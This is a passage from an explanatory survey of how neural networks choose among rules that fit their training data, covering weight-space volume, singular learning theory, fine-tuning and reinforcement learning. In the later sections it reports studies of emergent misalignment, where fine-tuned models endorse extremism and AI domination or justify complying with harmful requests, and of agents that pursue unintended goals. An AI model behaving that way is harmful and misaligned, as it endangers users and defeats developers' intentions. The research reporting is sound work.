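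Early stopping helps when the early rule is better, as with misgrokking and fading in-context learning, and hurts when a network has yet to grok. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) point out in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* that many real runs stop before reaching any limit. They trained image networks to at least 99% training accuracy with different multipliers on the output, which control how much the features change. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the best test accuracy of one network was 53.57% with the default multiplier and 59.76% with a multiplier of one sixteenth. Even smaller multipliers did worse, and training beyond the peak lowered accuracy.

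In all of these cases, a developer who has inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers can track the network's answers to them well after training error reaches zero. If those answers are still changing at the end of the run, the rule has not settled.

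## Comparing solutions by how much of weight space they fill

Sharpness describes the loss around a single solution. Researchers also compare solutions by volume, meaning how much of the space of possible weights produces each one. If one rule fills far more of that space than another, training may end at that rule simply because its volume is larger.

### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct way to compare volumes is Guess and Check, which draws weights at random rather than training them by gradient descent, and repeats until a draw fits the training data. Over many successful draws, the fraction that follow a given rule estimates that rule's share of the volume of weights that fit the data.

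We can calculate these shares for the red circles and blue squares, with colour recorded as ±3. Suppose we draw the shape and colour weights from the same bell curve, centred on zero, and keep every pair that classifies the training examples correctly. About 55% of these pairs label the pale blue circle (2, −1) a square, and the rest label it a circle. Gradient descent started from zero always labels it a square. Volume favours the same label as the largest margin here, but only slightly.

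The volume hypothesis is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more volume than those that don't. If so, the network's architecture mostly determines which solution is found, and almost any method that fits the data would generalise. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) recount early support from Mingard and colleagues, who presented evidence in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions about as often as random sampling would. Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2022, after a random guessing method called Guess and Check did about as well on new data as gradient descent. In 2024 Peleg and Hein attributed this result to details of the experiment. In their own tests, random guessing did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

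### A proof for each side

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that both sides can be right. They studied networks that multiply several weight matrices together to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries, and the training data were 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The hidden table had rank one, meaning that all its rows were multiples of a single row. Gradient descent starting from small weights can find such a table from few measurements.

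Guess and Check fails when the network is wide. As the width grows, the entries of a random network's table behave more and more like independent random numbers. Knowing 15 of 25 independent numbers doesn't help predict the other ten, and the same holds for weighted sums that don't overlap. The successful guesses therefore do no better on new measurements than a single random guess that ignores the training data.

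Guess and Check succeeds when the network is deep. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product comes close to rank one by itself. Guesses that fit the measurements are then nearly always correct on the rest of the table, and the chance of failure falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

The theorem for deep networks relies on strong assumptions, including purely linear layers, weights rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size, and a hidden table with the same structure that random deep networks already have. Volume helps here because the architecture's bias happens to suit this task, but that bias may not suit other tasks.

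### More data narrows the gap

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because random guessing takes far too long with more. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, and mostly found support for the hypothesis.

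Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between using image networks whose weights are each either +1 or −1. This makes the number of possible networks finite, though still far too large to list. They sampled the networks with a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and was steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how many networks have each combination. The largest runs took over 600 hours.

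For the paper's basic network on handwritten digits, the table compares the test accuracy from gradient training with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Across three network designs and two datasets, the gap fell from 21–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600, though in one case it rose again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. The networks were small and had unusual weights, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

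These results concern ordinary test images. More data from the same source rules out weights that do badly on that source, but it can fail to rule out either of two candidate rules, as with the red circles. Pakman and colleagues also point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the test inputs as well as the training set. They therefore regard volume as a consequence of a more basic tendency of random networks to compute simple functions.

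### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of a region around individual trained networks. The region contains all weights that can be reached from the trained ones in a straight line without changing the network's outputs by more than a small amount. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that random starting weights would land in this region with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000.

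Scherlis and Belrose estimate this volume by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the outputs change too much. A few rare directions allow much longer moves than the rest and contain most of the volume, so a simple average is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved the estimate by searching flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores. They don't know how close the improved estimate is to the true volume, so comparisons between networks are more useful than individual estimates.

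One comparison used two image networks with low training loss. The researchers had "poisoned" one of them by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was smaller even when they measured it on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This suggests that measuring volume on familiar data can reveal a difference that does not show in the networks' answers. But the poisoned network's volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps. The comparison was also easier than one between two rules of similar complexity, because one network had learned additional bad behaviour and the other had not.

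### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the limit on loss tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a solution with a lower LLC keeps more of its volume.

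Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with the losses w² and a²b². Here they are beside a²+b², with a and b between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Size of region with loss below 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | ½ |
| a² + b² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ |

The last two losses both have two weights, but a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its good solutions form a cross instead of a point. A logarithmic factor also makes its low-loss region shrink a little more slowly than it would from the exponent alone. In general, if a network has d weights and the loss rises like a bowl in every direction, the LLC is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant weights, which lower the LLC.

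Rescaling the weights without changing any answer can change sharpness but not the LLC. However, networks that use different rules can have the same LLC. In the earlier network where each feature passes through its own pair of weights, every perfect fit satisfies the single condition u₁v₁ + 3u₂v₂ = 1. The loss rises in one direction and stays flat in the other three, so the LLC is ½ whether the network uses shape, colour or a mixture. The LLC gives only the rate at which volume shrinks, so solutions with the same LLC can have very different volumes.

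### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

The theory describes Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities before any data, and multiplies each one by how likely those weights make the training answers. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

With n training examples and an average loss of L per example, this factor is e^(−nL). Nearby weights count for little once their loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n, so the useful volume around a solution is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ). The solution's total share of the posterior is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

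F = nL + λ log n,

apart from smaller terms. The posterior favours the solution with the lower free energy.

Suppose one of two solutions is simpler, with an LLC lower by 2, but its loss is higher by 0.0001 per example. The higher loss raises its free energy by 0.0001n, and the lower LLC reduces it by 2 log n.

| Training examples | Cost of higher loss | Saving from lower LLC | Favoured solution |
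|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 13.8 | simpler |
| 100,000 | 10 | 23.0 | simpler |
| 250,000 | 25 | 24.9 | nearly even |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 27.6 | more accurate |

The simpler solution has the higher posterior probability up to about 250,000 examples, and the more accurate one does beyond that. These differences are log odds, so one solution is strongly favored on either side of the crossover. At 1,000 examples, the simpler solution is about 900,000 times as probable.

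When two candidate rules have exactly the same loss, the first term cancels and the choice depends on their LLCs. If those are also equal, as in the shape and colour network, the choice depends on the smaller terms that this formula leaves out.

### Estimating the LLC, and what can go wrong

Nobody can measure the volume of a region with millions of dimensions directly. Instead, researchers start at the trained weights and let them wander, using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the loss gradient, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back toward the start. The estimate is

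λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where nβ sets how strongly the loss resists the noise.

This works because the weights move farther in shallow directions than in steep ones, so every bowl-shaped direction adds the same amount, 1/(2nβ), to the average loss. A flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying the rise in loss by nβ therefore gives half the number of bowl-shaped directions. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 for the parentheses task, so an average rise of 0.05 would mean an LLC of 5.

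*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that the choice of β affects the estimate in practice, although in principle it should not. The paper also notes that the conditions for SGLD to sample correctly don't hold for all neural networks. The method is accurate for deep linear networks but can give unrealistic values for large networks.

*From Global to Local* (2025) found that standard SGLD with too large a step size can return a plausible but wrong LLC without any obvious warning. A version that adjusts the step size for each weight gave steadier results, and it failed outright when the step was too large, so the researcher knew to change the settings.

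The estimate can also fail in mid-training, before the weights reach a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that a loss with a constant slope and no curvature gives a negative estimate, whose size depends on how strongly the walk is pulled back toward its starting point. An alternative measure, the variance of the loss during the walk, needs no reference value, but computing the loss on random batches adds variance of its own. In networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected one rose late in training in all five networks.

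A correlation over the course of training can be misleading too. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compared an SGLD measurement with a probe for one kind of information inside a model. The typical correlation between the two was 0.75 across checkpoints from the whole run, and 0.60 after adjusting for checkpoint order. The correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05. Both quantities changed over training, but a short-term change in one barely helped predict a change in the other.

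### Grokking as a move to a lower LLC

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 seeds. While training accuracy stayed almost constant, the average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so the fall was not simply another measure of performance on new examples.

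Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss. It followed the LLC through the transition, but then began to rise while the LLC kept falling. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the remaining directions steeper. A researcher who tracked only curvature might have thought the solution was getting more complex.

The formulas for the LLC are weaker evidence than the measurements. With these settings, the formula gives at most 27,136 for a memorising network whose first layer is frozen, and it gives 80,896 for a general solution that uses all its units. The second number is larger mostly because both layers can vary, so the formulas can't show which rule is simpler. Experiments did confirm one prediction, that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

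Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the posterior favors from when training reaches it. The free-energy formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a grokking network trains on the same examples throughout. The LLC may explain why the general rule is the better final solution, but the delay in reaching it depends on the training dynamics. The weight-decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), is more useful for understanding that delay. Here λ is the strength of the decay, not the LLC.

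### A general rule that appears and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a change in the opposite direction in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 input-answer pairs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its answer was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The hidden weights in this sum defined the "task", which stayed the same within a sequence. The transformer had to predict each answer from its input and the pairs before it.

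The training tasks came from a fixed list of M tasks. A network could memorise the list and work out which task best matched the sequence. Or it could use ridge regression, which estimates a task's weights while keeping them small, and also works for tasks outside the list. Memorising gives a slightly lower training loss, but the advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

| Tasks in the list | What the networks did |
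|---|---|
| Very few | Went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then switched to memorising |
| 182 or 256 | Ended somewhere in between |
| 362 or more | Learned ridge regression and kept it |

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the free-energy formula. With very few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate. With more tasks, memorising becomes more complex, so networks learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. Their measurements partly support this. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at around the point where networks began to switch. But the memorising networks' LLC stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks had not fully learned the memorising rule.

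The formula also predicts that networks should eventually stop implementing ridge regression, however many tasks they are trained on. But in the experiments, networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept implementing it until training ended. The researchers list several possible reasons, such as limited capacity or too little training, without settling on one.

Using the formula this way also relies on an unproven analogy between training steps and extra examples. The trade-off leads only from simple solutions to more complex ones, so it doesn't explain grokking, where the LLC falls. Carroll and colleagues say the smaller terms in the free energy could allow such a drop.

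### Steering the parentheses task

If the LLC affects which rule a network learns, changing the LLCs should change the rule. Wang and Murfet tested this with the parentheses task, where Equal-Count and Nested both fit the training strings. They call their approach "patterning", or choosing training data to produce a particular kind of generalisation.

The researchers first needed to know how each training string affects each solution. The susceptibility of a solution to a string is the rate at which the solution's LLC would change if training gave that string slightly more weight. Researchers can estimate it without retraining by recording the loss on the string and the loss on the whole dataset during the SGLD walk, then calculating how the two vary together.

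According to the theory, adding strings that raise the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested should favour Nested. Under simplifying assumptions, the best small change gives each string extra weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 randomly chosen training strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They then averaged the susceptibilities of the three networks that best followed Nested, and of the three that most consistently followed Equal-Count. Among the strings that both rules reject, those with the largest differences fell into two recognisable types:

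- Almost nested: a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as `(())))`. These strings seemed to raise the LLC of Nested.
- Almost equal: a string with two more parentheses of one kind than the other, in which the closing ones are ahead at least as often as the opening ones, such as `))()`. These seemed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

They generated new strings of each type and made two new training sets by replacing some of the rejected strings in the original set of 200,000. One set contained two copies of each of 18,300 almost-nested strings, and the other contained four copies of each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They trained 100 three-layer networks on each set, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data. As before, a higher score means a network follows Nested more closely.

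| Training set | Mean score | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | none | none |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | raise Nested | Nested rose, Equal-Count barely changed |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | raise Equal-Count | both fell, Nested by much more |

With more almost-nested strings in the training set, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal strings, more networks learned Nested, but many still did not. Wang and Murfet attribute the stronger effect of almost-nested strings to their rarity. In a random sample of 100,000 strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding almost-nested strings changes the training set more.

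Wang and Murfet meant the second set to make Equal-Count more complex, but it made Nested simpler instead. The difference between the LLCs still moved in Nested's favour. The effect probably differed from the intended one because susceptibilities describe very small changes, while the experiment replaced a large part of the training set.

None of the added strings separates the two rules, since both rules reject all of them. The experiment therefore shows that developers can change how a network treats unfamiliar inputs by changing the mix of familiar ones. But before Wang and Murfet could measure the susceptibilities, they had to find networks that followed each rule, and for that they needed strings that separate the rules. A developer who already has these strings and knows the right answers could train on them instead. Patterning would be more useful if researchers could recognise the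 two kinds of solution without such strings.

The same method worked on the induction circuit of a small language model with three million parameters. This circuit is a group of attention heads that continues a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence. It barely formed when Wang and Murfet gave zero weight to the tokens most closely linked to it, and it formed earlier when they multiplied the weight of those tokens by two or four. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, though Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

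### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The main objection is that the theory describes the posterior, while developers train networks with gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Gradient descent settles much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, and the noise from random batches is stronger in steep directions, so even within one low-loss region the weights don't end up distributed according to the posterior. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that training ends up in each separate region with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.

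The parentheses task shows how large the mismatch might be. With 200,000 training strings and equal losses, an LLC difference of 1 would make one rule 200,000 times as probable as the other, if we ignore the smaller terms. If we sampled 100 networks from that posterior, they would almost certainly all follow the same rule, but the real networks split into two groups. This split doesn't refute the theory, because a loss difference of 0.00006 per string could cancel the effect of the LLC difference. But it suggests that the formula's odds are a poor estimate of how often each rule will appear.

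Volume alone also can't explain why the choice of optimizer affects which solution training reaches. SGD and the simplified Muon learned different rules from the same 14 combinations of input and output format, even though changing the optimizer doesn't change the volume of either solution. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods like Adam may partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions, which would explain why the optimizer matters.

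Wang and Murfet accept that the link between SGD and the posterior is a hypothesis, but they reply that they used the theory to choose their data and that the results of ordinary training then shifted in the predicted direction. The almost-nested strings are good evidence for this, because both the LLCs and the networks' answers changed as intended. The almost-equal strings are weaker evidence, because the LLCs did not change as planned.

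There may also be a simpler explanation. An almost-nested string breaks the Nested rule only at the end, so a network that looks for earlier violations would miss this one, while a network that counts parentheses would catch it. Extra strings of this kind might push gradient descent toward counting from early in training, regardless of the volumes of the final solutions. Comparing strings chosen by susceptibility with strings chosen by this reasoning would help show whether the LLC adds anything. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry in singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

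## Fine-tuned language models

Developers train most language models in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. These examples often fit several rules, and pretraining may already have largely determined which one the network learns.

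### Which assumptions fail

The margin theorems apply to training that fits every example. Pretraining never fits every example, and its loss stays well above zero, because the same opening words can continue in different ways. This also rules out full neural collapse.

Fine-tuning can come closer to fitting its examples, but it is usually short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models for 640 steps with a learning rate η of 0.00005 and a weight decay λ of 0.01. The weight-decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), is two million steps. Over the run, decay shrinks each weight by at most 0.03%, which is far too little to replace one rule with another the way grokking does.

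Fine-tuning also starts from weights that favour some solutions. In the two-feature example, starting weights of (5, 0) influenced the solution more than the tendency toward the largest margin did, for any realistic number of steps. If pretrained weights have a similar effect, a theory of where training ends up can't predict much about a fine-tuned model unless it also accounts for the starting weights.

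### Pretraining seeds with nearly the same loss

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much the starting point matters. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates and trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks. One task gave the distance between two cities, as in `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so a network could learn their locations only from how they related to one another.

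Yang and Park pretrained 278 networks for 656,000 steps each, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every network for about 33,000 steps on a new task: giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The separating inputs mixed cities from the two groups. A network with one map of the whole world could apply the same rule to these inputs, while a network that had fitted each group separately would fail.

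An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Networks whose pretraining data never related the two groups scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park treat only scores above 0.205 as generalisation.

| Best score on mixed groups during fine-tuning | Networks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
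| 0.205 or less | 216 |

The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Networks with a lower loss scored somewhat higher on average, but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. Accuracy on ordinary fine-tuning questions also predicted the scores poorly. Median accuracy was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed groups often did as well on the ordinary questions as those that succeeded.

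To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park picked 43 of the networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten different seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. In a second experiment, with seven networks chosen to cover the whole range of scores, it accounted for 90%. A good result seems to require a lucky combination of starting weights and data order. When the researchers recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten networks, a network's original score did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

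### Copying the representation of a better network

Yang and Park suspected that the networks differed in how they represented the cities internally. To test this, they took one of the best networks as a teacher and pulled the internal activity of two poor networks toward it. The extra loss was

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the activity after the fifth of six layers when the network reads the text x. They applied it first during some extra training on pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor networks to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead.

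| Treatment | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the teacher's outputs didn't help the networks generalise after fine-tuning, though it made them more like the teacher on pretraining text. Their top choice of next token there matched the teacher's 83–84% of the time, up from 81%.

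The representation is therefore a cause of the difference, though copying it worked only partially. In a separate version of the experiment, networks directly given the true coordinates scored 0.90, and those given shuffled coordinates scored 0.17. The pull toward the teacher also had to continue during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park applied it only beforehand, one network peaked at 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached 0.10. Part of the benefit must come from preventing fine-tuning from undoing the change.

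In a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, the most useful teachers were networks that generalised well when a penalty limited how fast their own representations could change. The teachers with the best scores after ordinary fine-tuning were not the most useful (the correlation between score and usefulness was −0.21).

Yang and Park repeated the copying with Pythia models, which come in ten versions per size that differ only in the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city is in, then tested them on people whose country the text had never stated. In a model with 160 million weights, copying a deep layer from a strong version raised a weak version's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while pulling the weak version toward its own original state raised it only to 0.26. The method also worked at 410 million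 weights, but only for deep layers and a gentle pull. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the pretraining seed may matter more or less in large ones.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a safety-trained model, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can endorse extremist politics, misogyny and domination by AI.

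The fine-tuning examples fit at least two behaviours. The model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become harmful in general. A remark like "I am bored" distinguishes the two, because only a generally harmful model would give a harmful reply.

Askin and colleagues built an artificial version in which both behaviours are exact. Each task has two valid kinds of answer, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They pretrained a small network on many combinations of task and topic, trained it to give one kind of answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the other kind in one combination. That kind spread to other combinations, and it spread more to new topics with the same task than to new tasks on the same topic.

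The new behaviour spread further from tasks that the network had already learned well when the last stage of training began, although this comparison covered only six tasks. For a hard task, the behaviour also spread further when more of the pretraining examples had used the second kind of answer.

Real language models showed a similar pattern. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, given in tasks such as tutoring and summarising. A model trained to give harmful tutoring on one topic usually misbehaved most when tutoring, and the topic made less difference.

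### Trying to reach the narrow behaviour

If the broad behaviour is only one of several solutions, a different training path might reach the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice for about 300 steps with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

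They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions. With 24 test questions, some pairs differed in alignment by 16 or 17 points out of 100. The largest gap fell to about four points with 200 general questions and about two with 320 questions about harmful topics, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. No schedule gave meaningfully better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss. Runs that fitted the risky advice better generally behaved worse on unrelated questions.

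This fits earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, but it doesn't show that training can't reach the narrow one. The experiment changed only the schedule, on one model and one dataset, and the loss curves ended close together. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues leave open whether the runs reached the same solution or several solutions that all cause misalignment.

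### Predicting misbehaviour before fine-tuning

The same researchers used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get harmful answers. They recorded the activity on each test question and fitted a linear model to predict the question's later score. The linear model explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. Activity from the pretrained model, before any safety training, worked about as well.

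Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler geometric measure. For each of 822 test prompts, they calculated the distance between the original model's activity on that prompt and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was close to zero in the original models, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that invite harmful answers.

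The correlation of −0.73 makes single prompts look more predictable than they are. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the best-performing layer.

They also rewrote the fine-tuning data in another format to change the distance. For example, one dataset contained unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the rewritten version presented the same answer as the output of a short computer function. Across the datasets and models, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice or chat format with the same content. The distance measure predicts this result because most test questions look more like requests for advice than like code.

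These results suggest that models don't simply learn either a narrow or a broad behaviour. The harmful behaviour fades with distance from the fine-tuning data, so there may be no sharp line between the two. There may also be more than one harmful behaviour. In one model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar internal directions linked to misalignment (a cosine of 0.77), but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one (−0.04).

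### How answer length can change the result

Some findings about emergent misalignment depend on surface properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

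Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so answer length mainly casts doubt on the claim that it is easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues found that safe data from almost any combination of task and topic brought misalignment close to zero, and results like these should be checked for the effect of answer length.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether a sudden turn in the direction of the fine-tuned weights could warn of misalignment, since earlier work had linked such a turn to its start. They saw a turn at around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. They saw many turns in later rounds of training, with no consistent relation to misalignment. Their behavioural test used only eight questions, so it could have missed small changes.

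Developers sometimes mix harmless examples into the fine-tuning data to prevent emergent misalignment, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether this works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, which uses short questions. Lengthening the questions substantially changed the measured misalignment in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The paper also identifies a region of the model's internal activity that predicts whether a set of harmless examples will help. Rewriting harmless examples to fall inside that region substantially reduced misalignment, which is better evidence than a correlation alone.

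### Why an early checkpoint can mislead

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested it throughout training on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Step | Following instructions | Writing code | Length of instruction answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 37.5% | 3,700 |
| 20 | 35.6% | 15.5% | 28,300 |
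| 40 | 45.4% | 38.6% | 14,000 |
| 160 | 61.7% | 48.2% | 6,900 |
| 640 | 68.4% | 54.5% | 3,800 |

By step 640, the model was better at both tasks than before training. A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that training on mathematics badly damages other abilities. Some earlier studies that found little benefit outside mathematics had trained only briefly.

Ren and colleagues think the model first copies the surface form of the worked solutions, especially their length, and only later learns to use steps such as checking an answer or going back to fix a mistake. The answer lengths support this, but they also suggest that part of the dip came from the test's limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Many answers at step 20 probably hit that limit before they finished.

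Recovery also depended on the data and the starting model. When Qwen3-14B trained on the same problems with short solutions of uneven quality, its instruction-following score ended at 52.8%, well below where it started. The score of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 26.5% when it trained on the long solutions, and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test.

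A recovery in one behaviour does not guarantee that others have recovered. Training on the long solutions made all three models tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests. The share of Qwen3-14B's answers to such requests that included reasoning to justify complying, such as "for educational purposes", rose from 6% before training to 67% afterwards. It was 31% when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

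### What the starting point explains and what further training explains

The starting point accounts for most of the difference between Yang and Park's networks, which all had the same fine-tuning. Within a single run, the starting point is fixed, so the difference between step 20 and step 640 depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. The two effects also interact, since further training improved Qwen3-14B but did little for the smallest model.

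Later training sometimes can't make up for what pretraining left out. Yang and Park pretrained some networks on data that never related the Americas to the rest of the world, then supplied the missing relations in a later stage. None of the 25 runs generalised to groups that mixed the two regions. Copying the representation of a teacher that had seen both regions together raised the score of one network without these relations from 0.08 to 0.32.

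Further training can also reverse early gains. Two networks' scores peaked above 0.30 but fell to between 0.25 and 0.27 by the end of ordinary fine-tuning. Similarly, in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on selected internal features prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned with more passes. This suggests that the loss keeps pushing the model toward the broad behaviour even when a constraint prevents it at first. These experiments didn't measure whether the broad solution has a larger margin or fills more volume.

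The geometry of the pretrained network was also hard to use as a predictor. Yang and Park tried summaries such as how many directions the representation used and how far apart the two groups of cities were, but none had an absolute correlation above 0.16 with the score after fine-tuning. A short experiment, fine-tuning the networks with the penalty on changes to the representation, was more informative. Accuracy on ordinary questions then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of clustering near the top, and ranking the networks by this accuracy placed those that generalised to mixed groups above those that didn't about 95% of the time. A developer could run this test without separating inputs, although so far it has worked only in the artificial world of cities.

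## Goals learned by reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also find several rules that fit, and these may amount to different goals. The agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward when things go well. Training adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that the agent earns more reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

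The earlier example of an agent that ignored a moved coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally still went to the end.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Levels where the coin has been moved are separating inputs for the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end".
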